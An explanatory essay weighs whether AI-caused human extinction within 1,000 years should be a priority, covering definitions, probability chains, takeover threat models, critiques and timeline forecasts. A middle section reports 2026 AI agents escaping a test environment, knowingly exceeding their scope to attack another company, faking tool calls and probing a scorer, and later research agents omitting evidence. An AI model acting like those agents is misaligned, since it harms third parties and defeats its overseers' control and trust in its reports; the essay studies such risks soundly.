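# AI-caused human extinction within 1,000 years: whether it should be a priority, and how far experts and the public disagree

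## What does it mean to call AI-caused extinction within 1,000 years a priority?

AI-caused human extinction is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems, or people using them, cause the death of every human being. Researchers disagree about whether it could happen, how, and how soon. They also disagree about how much money, work and political attention should go into preventing it, when the same resources could go to disease, poverty or the risk of nuclear war. These disagreements are partly separate, because two people can accept the same probability of extinction and still differ over what should be done about it.

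A compact version of the case for doing more appeared in 2022 on the Effective Altruism Forum. The forum is the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good with limited resources. On 31 May of that year Johnston (2022), in *Which possible AI impacts should receive the most additional attention?*, invited readers to propose effects of advanced AI that deserve more attention than they get. His own example of a suitable answer was "AI causes the extinction of people in the next 1000 years". A contributor then proposed exactly that, and gave four reasons:

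- Extinction would be very bad. The contributor tied this to the point of view of people who want the future to be big and utopian, so a reader without that hope needs some other reason to agree.
- A thousand years is a sensible window, long enough to cover most forecasts for very advanced AI and short enough to leave out absurdly remote chains of cause and effect.
- The chance is not vanishingly low. The contributor named no figure, and 1% and 40% would both satisfy the premise.
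- People outside effective altruism do not take the risk as seriously as its likelihood and severity warrant. The contributor offered this as an impression, without evidence.

These premises depend on each other. Calling the risk neglected means that outsiders give it less attention than its badness and probability together would justify. A critic who puts the chance of extinction at one in a billion can therefore agree that outsiders do almost nothing about it but deny that they neglect it. The 1,000-year window is different because it only determines which extinctions count and gives no reason to care about them.

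### Who would settle the question?

Johnston wanted proposals "nearly concrete enough" for a prediction tournament or market, and admitted that his example falls short in two ways.

It might be hard to establish that AI was responsible for human extinction. Suppose a government uses an AI model to design a pathogen that kills everyone, or an automated warning system misreads its sensors and sets off a nuclear war that nobody survives. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates four ways a catastrophe could begin: a system pursues objectives its developers did not intend, people use a working system to do harm, an organisation fails to manage what it has built, or competitors rush unsafe systems into use. Someone who counts only the first will give a lower probability of AI-caused extinction than someone who counts all four, even if they agree on every fact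 about the technology.

A counterfactual test is too broad, though it may seem the natural fix. Under this test, AI caused the extinction if people would have survived had they built, used or governed AI differently. That would include extinction by a natural pandemic that a better-run AI programme could have stopped, which the contributor is unlikely to have meant.

Johnston also admits that the question is flawed because nobody would be left to resolve it after an extinction. In a prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay out if an event occurs. A contract on human extinction can never pay its holder, so even a trader who felt certain of the event would have no financial reason to buy, and the market price would be a poor guide to the real odds. Traders who bet on survival for the full period would have to wait until 3022 to collect. Forecasters can build a track record only on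 shorter and smaller questions about AI.

Neither problem makes the sentence meaningless. It will turn out true or false whether or not anyone can score it, and Johnston judged it concrete enough for his purposes. The problems still limit the evidence, because any probability anyone gives it is a judgement that no track record on the question itself can support.

### Extinction, existential catastrophe and disempowerment

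Sienicki and Sienicki use "extinction" in the strict biological sense, meaning that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. A disaster that killed billions but left survivors would not count. If the survivors could not have children, humanity would become extinct only when the last of them died. That delay can matter when there is a deadline. If everyone became infertile in 3000, the last deaths would probably come after the thousand years had ended.

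The strict sense is also harder to argue for, because people live scattered across the planet and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees. Anyone who shows that AI could wreck the world's institutions still has to explain how the remaining people would die.

Forecasting studies sometimes use a looser definition of extinction. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which it wrote up with Hadshar. The 169 forecasters included 80 superforecasters, generalists with a record of high accuracy on short-term questions. The tournament counted a world population below 5,000 as extinction. For most purposes the difference from literal extinction is small, but the tournament's definition includes some futures from which humanity might recover.

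"Existential catastrophe" is a wider term than "extinction". According to *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom brought "existential risk" into this debate in 2002, defining it as the threat of an outcome that would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Toby Ord, another philosopher, wrote in 2020 of the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction would do this, and so would a collapse from which civilisation could never recover.

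A third way is permanent disempowerment, in which humans survive but lose control over their future for good. Sienicki and Sienicki apply the term only when people no longer have meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and have no realistic means of regaining it. Ordinary delegation, however extensive, does not qualify as long as people can revoke it.

The same future can count differently under these definitions. Suppose that in 2500 ten billion people live in good health and comfort, but AI systems make every decision of consequence and humans can never regain control. Johnston's sentence is false of this world so far, because humanity has not gone extinct. The world is, however, a clear case of permanent disempowerment. Whether it is also an existential catastrophe depends on how much of humanity's potential was lost along with control, and Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge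 that the answer involves value judgements about which forms of influence matter. Joseph Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), needed a separate premise for the claim that the permanent and unintended disempowerment of nearly all humans would be an existential catastrophe, and he granted that a reader could question it.

Humans could also go extinct without humanity's potential being lost. Suppose that humans die out but leave behind digital minds they created, which go on to build a flourishing civilisation. Humanity in the biological sense would be extinct. But Ord asked readers to include in "humanity" any new kinds of moral agents that humans give rise to, and on that reading the potential may have survived. *Are existential risks just about humanity?* relies on this passage from Ord. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, finds no clear agreement on what the word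 means in discussions of human extinction, and argues that whether and how we ought to prevent extinction often depends on the meaning we choose.

All this matters when people quote numbers. If every human extinction counts as an existential catastrophe, then the probability of extinction can be at most the probability of existential catastrophe:

P(extinction) ≤ P(extinction or irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment)

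A forecaster who gives a 20% chance of existential catastrophe could consistently give a 1% chance of extinction, because the 20% is only an upper limit on extinction. MacAskill, a philosopher who helped to found effective altruism, corrected a similar mistake in a forum comment. He pointed out that a 20% existential risk does not imply an 80% chance of survival, since people may survive an existential catastrophe. The mistake is easy to make because even careful writers use the terms loosely. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review article, first explains that existential risk also covers irrecoverable collapse and some dystopias, then restricts the term to scenarios that bear on extinction so that the two terms can be used interchangeably.

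Even the broader term has no settled definition. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, asks whether to judge a catastrophe by how the future actually turns out or by the prospects at the time, and, if by prospects, whether the loss is one of potential or of expected value (the value of each possible future, weighted by its probability). The difference matters because, as Carlsmith points out, a totalitarian regime or a ruling AI system might be able to choose a wonderful future but not do so, just as a person is able to jump out of a window but will not. Little potential would then be lost, but nearly all the expected value would be. Measuring that loss of expected value requires some view of how much the future was worth beforehand. "Extinction" avoids most of these difficulties, which is a fair argument for the contributor's narrower wording, but it leaves out the world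 of 2500 in which people are comfortable and powerless.

### A priority over what?

"Priority" can mean at least three things: that preventing extinction from AI deserves more effort than it gets now, that it should rank alongside preventing pandemics and nuclear war, or that it should come before everything else.

Johnston asked whether AI's existential risk should receive a lot more attention, given the work already under way inside and outside effective altruism. His title asked which impacts deserve the *most* additional attention, and other people in the thread proposed entrenched totalitarian rule and suffering on a vast scale. Ranking causes by how much more attention they deserve is different from ranking them by the total they should receive, because a cause that now receives very little can deserve the largest increase and still end up with a small budget.

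The best-known claim that AI-caused extinction ranks equally with other major risks is a one-sentence statement that hundreds of AI researchers signed in 2023. It called for preventing such extinction to be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks", such as pandemics and nuclear war, as quoted in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). Its writer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, disagreed with the grouping because he found pandemics and nuclear war more tangible concerns. The statement doesn't specify how much each risk should get. A person could sign it and think that AI already gets its fair share, or that all three risks deserve far more.

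Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026), a contribution to a study of human resilience, argues that other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct. It predicts that AI will surpass human intelligence across the board in roughly five years unless something changes course. Survival is a condition of everything else people value, but that alone does not show where the next dollar should go. A family depends on its house not burning down, yet it sensibly spends more on food than on smoke alarms, because a few alarms remove much of the danger and a fiftieth removes almost none. To put extinction above all other causes, one also has to show that further spending would keep lowering the risk by enough to justify it.

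A health minister could decide that her government spends far too little on the dangers of AI, double that spending, and still put hospitals first without contradicting herself.

Surveys suggest that many people hold something like this combination of views, at least about extinction from any cause. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports a July 2022 survey in which 185 Americans estimated what share of global income goes to reducing the risk of extinction and said what share should. The median answers were 2% and 11%. In March 2024, another 251 Americans ranked eight issues. Extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transportation and car crashes. The samples were small and recruited online, and the questions did not single out AI,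 so the figures are more useful for illustrating the distinction than for measuring opinion on the contributor's claim.

Whether people call extinction a priority depends heavily on how the question is worded. In the 2022 sample, 62.7% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general", when the question named no competing priorities. The same people also said how likely extinction would have to be this century to deserve the highest priority. Their median threshold was 30%, while their median estimate of the actual chance was 5%, and 71.4% set a threshold above their own estimate. If everyone answered both questions, at least 34% of the sample called extinction the top priority but also judged it, by their own numbers, too unlikely to be one. Majority support for putting extinction first may therefore reflect little more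 than a belief that it matters.

### The test of scale, neglectedness and tractability

Effective altruists have a standard way to compare causes, which they developed for choosing among fields as different as global health, animal welfare and AI. They ask how much good it would do to solve a problem (its scale), how few resources already go to it (its neglectedness), and how far extra resources would get towards solving it (its tractability). In its quantitative form the test is a product:

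good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The middle terms cancel, leaving the good that one more dollar does. The last factor accounts for neglectedness. An extra $1 million increases funding by 1% for a problem that receives $100 million a year, but by 0.001% for one that receives $100 billion.

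Because the test concerns the next dollar, it mainly helps us judge whether a cause deserves more than it gets now. The answer can change as money arrives or the world changes. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, describes such a shift among longtermists, who hold that effects on the far future matter greatly in deciding what to do now. Her impression is that they give more weight than they used to to AI dangers other than extinction. She suggests several possible reasons, including that the technical problem of making AI safe looks more promising than it did, that AI has advanced fast, and that people worry about American governance. She adds that the reasons may be partly sociological.

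By this test, the contributor's case is incomplete because none of its four premises concerns tractability. The badness of extinction and its probability together bear on scale, and outsiders' inattention bears on neglectedness. All four premises could be true even if nobody could do anything about the risk, in which case more money would achieve nothing.

Most people seem to accept that humanity can reduce the risk of extinction in general. In Coleman and colleagues' 2022 sample, 92.4% said that humanity could take actions that would at least slightly reduce it. When a later study asked 568 Americans whether society could *meaningfully* reduce the risk this century, a smaller majority, 66.9%, leaned towards yes. But it is easy to agree that a risk could be reduced slightly, and the researchers point out that someone can think the risk reducible in principle while doubting that anyone knows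 which actions would work. For AI, that doubt is a much stronger objection to spending billions on prevention than to paying a few researchers to find out whether prevention is possible.

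## Is there good reason to think the chance is not negligible?

The contributor gave no argument for the premise that the chance of extinction is not vanishingly low. People who do argue for it mostly rely on four linked claims about highly capable AI.

1. AI comes to exceed human ability. Companies build systems that outperform people at the things that confer power, such as research, planning and persuasion. In many versions these systems then design still better ones, a feedback loop that the mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965 and that people now call recursive self-improvement or an intelligence explosion.
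2. The goals of these systems differ from ours. Developers do not write down a modern system's aims line by line. They adjust billions of numerical parameters until its behaviour scores well in training, and they cannot reliably tell from the parameters what it will pursue in unfamiliar situations.
3. The systems gain the means to act on those goals. People might hand over factories and networks because it pays to do so, or a system might get control by hacking, hiring or persuading.
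4. Human survival gets in the way. People use land and energy that the system could put to other uses, and they might try to switch it off.

An AI could cause human extinction without hating people. In the standard illustration, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips takes over the world's resources, including those that people need to stay alive. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) applies the term "cognitive indifference" to a superintelligence that uses the planet without regard for whether humans exist.

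Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is the bluntest current statement of the argument. A reader could accept the claim in the title and still think extinction unlikely because she expects governments to stop anyone from building such a system. Yudkowsky and Soares distrust single estimates of doom. They explain in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the book's website, that someone may give a high figure because she thinks the world can't prevent a catastrophe or because she thinks it can but won't.

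People could also cause extinction by deliberately misusing AI, even if AI systems do exactly what their users ask. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that current models already make it more likely that someone will use biological weapons. But few people want everyone dead, including themselves, and killing millions is much easier than killing everyone, so misuse seems more likely to cause a catastrophe than extinction.

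### Multiplying the links

Suppose a forecaster gives the first link an 80% chance, the second 40%, the third 30% and the fourth 25%. These numbers are only for illustration. She multiplies them:

0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.024

Her answer is 2.4%. This is correct only if each number is the chance that a link holds given that all the earlier ones hold. It is easy to estimate each link on its own instead, which can make the product badly wrong.

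To see why, suppose she doesn't know whether advanced AI is hard or easy to control, and thinks the two equally likely. If it is hard, the last three links have chances of 70%, 50% and 40%. If it is easy, each has a chance of 10%. The averages are the same 40%, 30% and 25% as before, but she should work through the whole chain in each case and average afterwards:

hard: 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.112

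easy: 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0008

average: (0.112 + 0.0008) ÷ 2 = 0.0564

Her estimate of the risk is now 5.6%, more than twice her first answer, because the links tend to hold or fail together. If AI's goals turn out to differ from ours, she is probably in the hard case, so she should raise the probability of the third link from 30% to 45%. Correlation can also lower the estimate. Early signs of bad goals might frighten governments into keeping AI away from anything dangerous, which would make the third link less likely when the second holds.

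Neither case in the example has a risk close to 5.6%. Bates's main concern in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* is that averages mislead in this way when the inputs could be wrong by orders of magnitude. Bates calculated a best estimate of about 1.6% for catastrophe from out-of-control AI, but preferred to say that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%. The average still matters for decisions about spending, because an even chance of being in the hard case is a reason to prepare for it.

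The estimate also depends on the number of steps. Someone who splits the story into ten steps and gives each a probability of 80% gets about 11%. Splitting it into twenty steps at 80% each lowers the estimate to about 1%, without any new evidence about AI.

A chain also covers only one route. If misuse adds an independent 1% chance of extinction, the total in the example becomes

1 − (1 − 0.0564) × (1 − 0.01) ≈ 0.066

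or 6.6%. A low figure for one detailed story is therefore weak evidence that the total is low, unless the other stories are much less likely.

### Could AI kill everyone?

In 2025 a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician at RAND published a study of whether an AI that tried to exterminate humanity could succeed. They set aside whether it would try. They hypothesized that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They then tried to disprove this hypothesis by looking for ways AI might exploit nuclear war, pathogens or climate change. They counted only extinction in the strict sense.

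Michael Vermeer, the scientist on the team, summarised the results in Scientific American. The team thinks nuclear weapons would probably not cause human extinction. Even if AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, they would throw up less ash than the asteroid impact that killed off the dinosaurs and could not irradiate all usable farmland.

Pathogens worried the researchers more. One that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. The team judged that engineered pathogens could probably approach 100% lethality, but an attacker would still have to reach the communities that isolated themselves. People could survive ordinary climate warming by moving, to the poles if necessary. Industrial gases far more potent than carbon dioxide could make the whole planet uninhabitable, but someone would have to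 produce them on an enormous scale and evade international monitoring.

According to the team, an AI would need four things to cause extinction by any of these routes. It would have to adopt extinction as a goal, gain control of the relevant physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding its actions for long enough, and keep operating after society collapsed. None of the scenarios could happen by accident. The team concluded that extinction would be very hard to bring about but not impossible, and Vermeer thinks that someone could plausibly create an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps without meaning to. The team gave no probability and doubted that such forecasts help policymakers.

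The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on these dangers, replied in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that RAND had used the wrong threshold, because those who seize power seldom do it by killing all their subjects. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. The group argued that an AI that took control in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any means and at any pace.

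This weakens RAND's case that the practical obstacles are large, since isolated communities offer little protection against a power that has centuries to find them. But the example also shows a gap in the reply, because most people in the Netherlands survived when the country lost control of its affairs. Disempowerment leads to extinction only if the AI also aims to kill everyone or pursues something else that does.

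The Observatory also objected that RAND considered only three kinds of threat, when a superintelligence might find others. One reader replied that the Observatory could have given a concrete example. The possibility of unknown methods is a reason not to be certain of survival, but it doesn't help much in estimating the probability of extinction.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think the argument goes wrong at an earlier step. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI with electricity and the internet. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, but they think people will have many chances to prevent capability from turning into power, by which they mean the ability to modify one's environment.

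Their first reason is that organisations change slowly. Electric motors didn't show up in productivity statistics until nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and working practices to benefit from them. Adoption is even slower in areas where mistakes can be fatal.

Slow adoption also gives people time to find faults. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot sent to buy paperclips "as quickly as possible". If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. An AI that took its instructions literally enough to turn the world into paperclips would thus fail long before anyone gave it the power to do so.

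A cleverer system might behave well until it had enough power to stop pretending. Narayanan and Kapoor treat this as an engineering problem, which defenders can address by examining the inside of the system, using other AI systems to detect deception, and putting further safeguards around whatever it might attack. They also predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They give little weight to persuasion tests in which people give up small sums to charity, because people often do so willingly. If their prediction is right, it will be harder for an AI to recruit the human help RAND thought it would need.

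An incident in July 2026 counts against the claim that AI systems must earn trust before they can do serious harm. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test on agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. The agents were not supposed to have internet access, but they got out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, an unrelated AI company, according to *The Hugging Face Incident*. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports an estimate by investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and that about 700 joined the attack. METR later judged that the agents' main aim was to find out how the test's scorer worked, although early accounts had supposed that they wanted the answer key.

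At least some agents in that year's hacking incidents generated text acknowledging the limits they broke. The newsletter *Against Moloch 38* quotes one agent's reasoning: "External infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope." The agent carried on because the task seemed impossible otherwise and other agents were doing the same.

These agents had not passed through the stages of trust that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Nobody had put them in charge of anything, but they still reached an outside company. The two researchers could reply that the test environment was badly secured and that they recommend better security. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they acknowledge that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. They were writing about human attackers, but the point seems to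 apply also to an AI system that breaks out on its own. They propose building resilience through measures such as better defences for hospitals and power grids and closer screening of orders for synthetic biological material.

The incident supports the second and third links in a limited form, since the agents pursued an aim their developers had not intended and found means nobody had given them. It provides almost no evidence for the fourth, because the agents were pursuing a test result and people's survival was not an obstacle to getting it. They also did not show that they could control weapons or factories, or keep running without human help. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged today's systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control.

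Other critics reject the basic premise of the normal-technology view. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI like earlier inventions. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects to how Narayanan and Kapoor set aside "speculative" risks, meaning those whose true probability might turn out to be zero. Narayanan and Kapoor's example was an asteroid that astronomers gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the matter. Astronomers thought 2% was high enough to keep watching the asteroid, so it is an odd example to use in support of setting such risks aside.

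### What nobody had observed by 2025

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, makes a more empirical case against the chain. He argues that the chain requires sustained recursive self-improvement, autonomous strategic awareness and lethal misalignment that nobody can fix, and that no one had observed any of these by November 2025. Attempts at self-improvement had produced modest gains that levelled off after a cycle or two. Human researchers had devised every major advance in design, and performance had risen smoothly with computing power, without the sudden acceleration that an intelligence explosion would produce. He concludes that 60 years without the predicted phenomena should make us more sceptical that catastrophe is near.

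He is right that absence of evidence can count, but how much it counts depends on what we should have expected to see by now. Take someone who starts with a 10% belief that the danger is real. If it is real, suppose there was an 80% chance of seeing none of the warning signs before 2026, because AI was still too weak. If it isn't, she would certainly see none. Her belief should then fall to

(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.082

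or about 8%. To get a much larger drop, El Louadi would have to show that the signs should have appeared already.

One of his statistics is also weaker than it looks. He reports that annual spending on research and development rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI models, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. But no model can score above 100%, so gains have to shrink as scores approach that limit, however fast the underlying ability is growing.

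El Louadi's record does not include the events of 2026. The Hugging Face agents coordinated with one another and knowingly exceeded their task, and MINT Research notes that at least 96 transcripts contained successfully faked calls to software tools. This is at least a partial case of the autonomous strategic behaviour that El Louadi had not found. It killed no one, and it does not show that engineers cannot fix the cause.

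Evidence on AI-led research is more mixed. In one small example, agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, did some of the analysis for the investigation of the incident, and they repeatedly left out evidence, made errors and expressed too much confidence. More capable research agents would not settle the dispute either, because Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay already noted that AI development relies heavily on AI and predicted that automation would gradually increase. Good's loop also requires AI systems to choose the research, judge the results and produce successors that do all this better, with the gains growing each time. Newport, in *Superintelligence Is a Fairy Tale But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, calls the appeal to self-improvement a way of avoiding the technical details, and proponents do still need to explain how the loop would keep going.

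### How far to trust any number

Narayanan and Kapoor also have an objection that doesn't depend on their view of AI as normal technology. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that nobody has a sound method for estimating the chance of extinction from AI. An insurer can predict car accidents from past accidents, but there are no past AI extinctions, and we can learn little about losing control of a superintelligence from the industrial revolution or the extinction of animals. Astronomers can calculate the risk from large asteroids because they have a physical model and data on thousands of small impacts. Nobody has such a model for technology and politics. Estimates of AI risk therefore rest on personal judgement, and in the 2022 tournament described earlier, even the informed estimates differed by a factor of 100 or more.

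A forecaster's good track record on other questions does not show that their estimates for very unlikely events are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a figure below 1%. Both could have good track records on other questions, yet that forecaster might rate a one-in-a-million danger 10,000 times too high.

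Let ε be the 1% floor, and suppose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Only a fraction ε of events fall below the floor. On those events, the two forecasters' expected logarithmic scores, a standard measure of accuracy, differ by an amount of order ε, so the difference averages about ε² across all events. Random noise in the average score shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts. We would therefore need about 1/ε⁴ forecasts, or 100 million, to tell the forecasters apart. With the Brier score, another common measure, we would need about a trillion.

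The result is striking, but it concerns overestimates of rare events and does not show that extinction is rare. titotal makes a related point in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. A trend line based on deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but it would describe current technology, and people are worried about future systems. For the same reason, the Hugging Face incident cannot supply the missing base rate. We can learn something from it about how agents behave under test, but we have no way to convert that into deaths.

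A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asked whether uncertainty undermines low estimates too, since if nobody can justify 10%, nobody can justify one in a billion either. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want governments to restrict people's freedom. That is a reasonable principle for policy, but it gives a private donor, or anyone who simply wants to know the risk, no reason to think the chance is negligible. *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends the use of probabilities in such debates.

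*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) suggests expressing how little we know with three numbers that sum to one: how certain we are that catastrophe will happen, how certain we are that it won't, and how much we don't know. Two people might both put the chance at 25% but有 different amounts of evidence. One might answer [0.25, 0.75, 0], which claims a great deal of knowledge and 75% certainty of safety. The other might answer [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] because he has almost no evidence either way, and he gets 25% only because a quarter of the little he has points towards catastrophe.

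The second answer seems to fit the evidence on extinction better. RAND found routes that it could not rule out, while the sceptics have given reasons to doubt each step without showing that any of them must fail. Ignorance alone would not make the risk worth attention, and Narayanan and Kapoor point out that governments don't worry much about alien invasion. There is more reason to worry about AI, because companies are trying to build AI that surpasses people, and some of their agents have already broken out of the limits set for them. That is enough to reject a figure like one in a billion, but it gives little help in choosing between 0.1% and 10%.

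## Why look 1,000 years ahead, and what does the choice change?

The contributor wanted a window long enough to cover most forecasts of very advanced AI, but short enough to exclude extinctions linked to AI only by a remote chain of events over millions of years. A window of 100 years would meet both aims nearly as well, and the choice between them affects what an extinction probability such as 10% implies about acting now.

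### When might very advanced AI arrive?

In spring 2026, AI experts on a regular forecasting panel estimated when most of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. They defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance of the panel agreeing before 2100. If it does, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

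It is easy to misread 2050 as the year by which AGI is as likely as not, but that date ignores the 20% chance that the panel won't agree before 2100. If we treat the experts' medians as the views of a single forecaster, we can multiply them:

by 2039: 0.8 × 0.25 = 20%

by 2050: 0.8 × 0.50 = 40%

by 2065: 0.8 × 0.75 = 60%

Her probability reaches 50% sometime between 2050 and 2065. A ten-year window would leave out most of her probability, while a hundred-year window would include at least 80% of it.

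Other forecasters expect faster progress. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" was mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's was mid-2030. By their definition, an automated coder is an AI so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is a later milestone.

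In August the AI Futures Project moved its dates slightly earlier and added a simpler method, which starts from how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that they now work twice as fast as they would without AI, that the gain (the speed-up minus one) doubles every five months, and that a 20-fold speed-up would correspond to an automated coder. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19:

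log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, and 4.2 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

If the gain took a year to double, the answer would be a little over four years. The doubling time would have to exceed 23 years to push the date beyond a century, so a forecaster who expects anything like the current trend doesn't need a thousand-year window. These forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so they leave out any slowdown that governments impose. One of the forecasters also thought the model's output was overconfident, so he lowered its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%, and its nearly 90% chance by January 2035 to 80%.

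In October 2026, the median forecast among about 1,900 Metaculus forecasters for the arrival of the first general AI system was November 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036.

Such dates change. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026* (2026) tracks individual forecasters. In 2025 only one of them moved their AGI date earlier, but everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 did so. A question with a long window doesn't have to be rewritten each time forecasts change.

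A long window also covers the forecasts of people who expect AI to take much longer. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), experts' answers change substantially with the framing of the question. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, but for the automation of every occupation they put the 50% date at 2116. Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that there isn't enough evidence to say precisely when AI will transform the world. *Monday AI Radar 18* gives his 80% range as 3 to 100 years. If he splits the remaining 20% equally between earlier and later dates, he gives a 10% chance to dates that a 100-year window would miss.

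The mathematician Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, doubts that AGI is near. He argues that current systems improve at objectives people supply, and asks what objective would have led from Newtonian mechanics to general relativity. AGI would not arrive within a hundred years if the answer takes centuries to find, or within any period if nobody ever finds it.

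The arrival of advanced AI is also a separate event from extinction. Metaculus forecasters gave a 1% chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI, though only 168 people answered. An AI that took control could leave people alive for centuries, as the Existential Risk Observatory argued in its reply to RAND. That possibility is a better reason for the contributor's 1,000-year horizon than forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive.

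### From a yearly chance to a thousand-year total

The hazard is the chance that extinction happens in a given period, provided it has not happened before. If the hazard in every period is h, humanity gets through one period with probability 1 − h and through T periods in a row with probability (1 − h)^T. The chance of extinction at some point in those T periods is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − h)^T

Suppose someone puts the chance of AI-caused extinction at 10% over 1,000 years, or ten centuries, and thinks the hazard is constant. Then

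0.10 = 1 − (1 − h)^10, so h = 1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 0.0105

or about 1.05% per century. The answer is slightly above 1% because people can go extinct in a later century only if they survived the earlier ones. Per year, the hazard is about 1 in 9,500.

Nothing about AI suggests that the hazard is constant. It might be high while companies are learning to control the technology and fall once they succeed, or it might stay near zero until someone makes a discovery in the 26th century. Three profiles show how much the timing matters. With an *early* risk, the whole 10% falls within the next 50 years. With an *even* risk, the hazard stays at 1.05% per century. With a *late* risk, the hazard is zero for 500 years and the whole 10% falls in the 500 years after that. The table assumes a constant hazard within each period and, in its last row, that the even and late hazards continue unchanged after year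 1,000.

| Window | Early risk | Even risk | Late risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 years | 2.1% | 0.1% | 0 |
| 100 years | 10% | 1.05% | 0 |
| 1,000 years | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 million years | 10% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

The total risk over 1,000 years is the same in all three cases. But if people put off all preventive work for 30 years, the chance that humanity is extinct before anyone starts is 6.1% with the early risk, 0.3% with the even risk, and zero with the late risk.

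Or suppose that work done now halves the risk over the next hundred years but doesn't affect any later century. The total risk falls from 10% to 5% in the early case, from 10% to about 9.5% in the even case, and not at all in the late case. The reduction is ten times as large in the early case as in the even one.

A risk's size depends on its total probability and how bad the outcome would be, while its urgency depends on what people lose by waiting. All three risks are equally large in the contributor's sense, but on these numbers only the early one is urgent. Anyone who gives less weight to harms further in the future will see an even bigger gap.

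Known dangers also differ in how their risk is spread over time. *Timing of existential risk mitigation* contrasts asteroids, whose risk is roughly even over time, with climate change, which may do only moderate harm soon but much more later. Which work would help depends on when the harm comes. If climate change had very large effects within ten years, the cause would probably be an unforeseen feedback, and a plan for gradual warming might do little against it.

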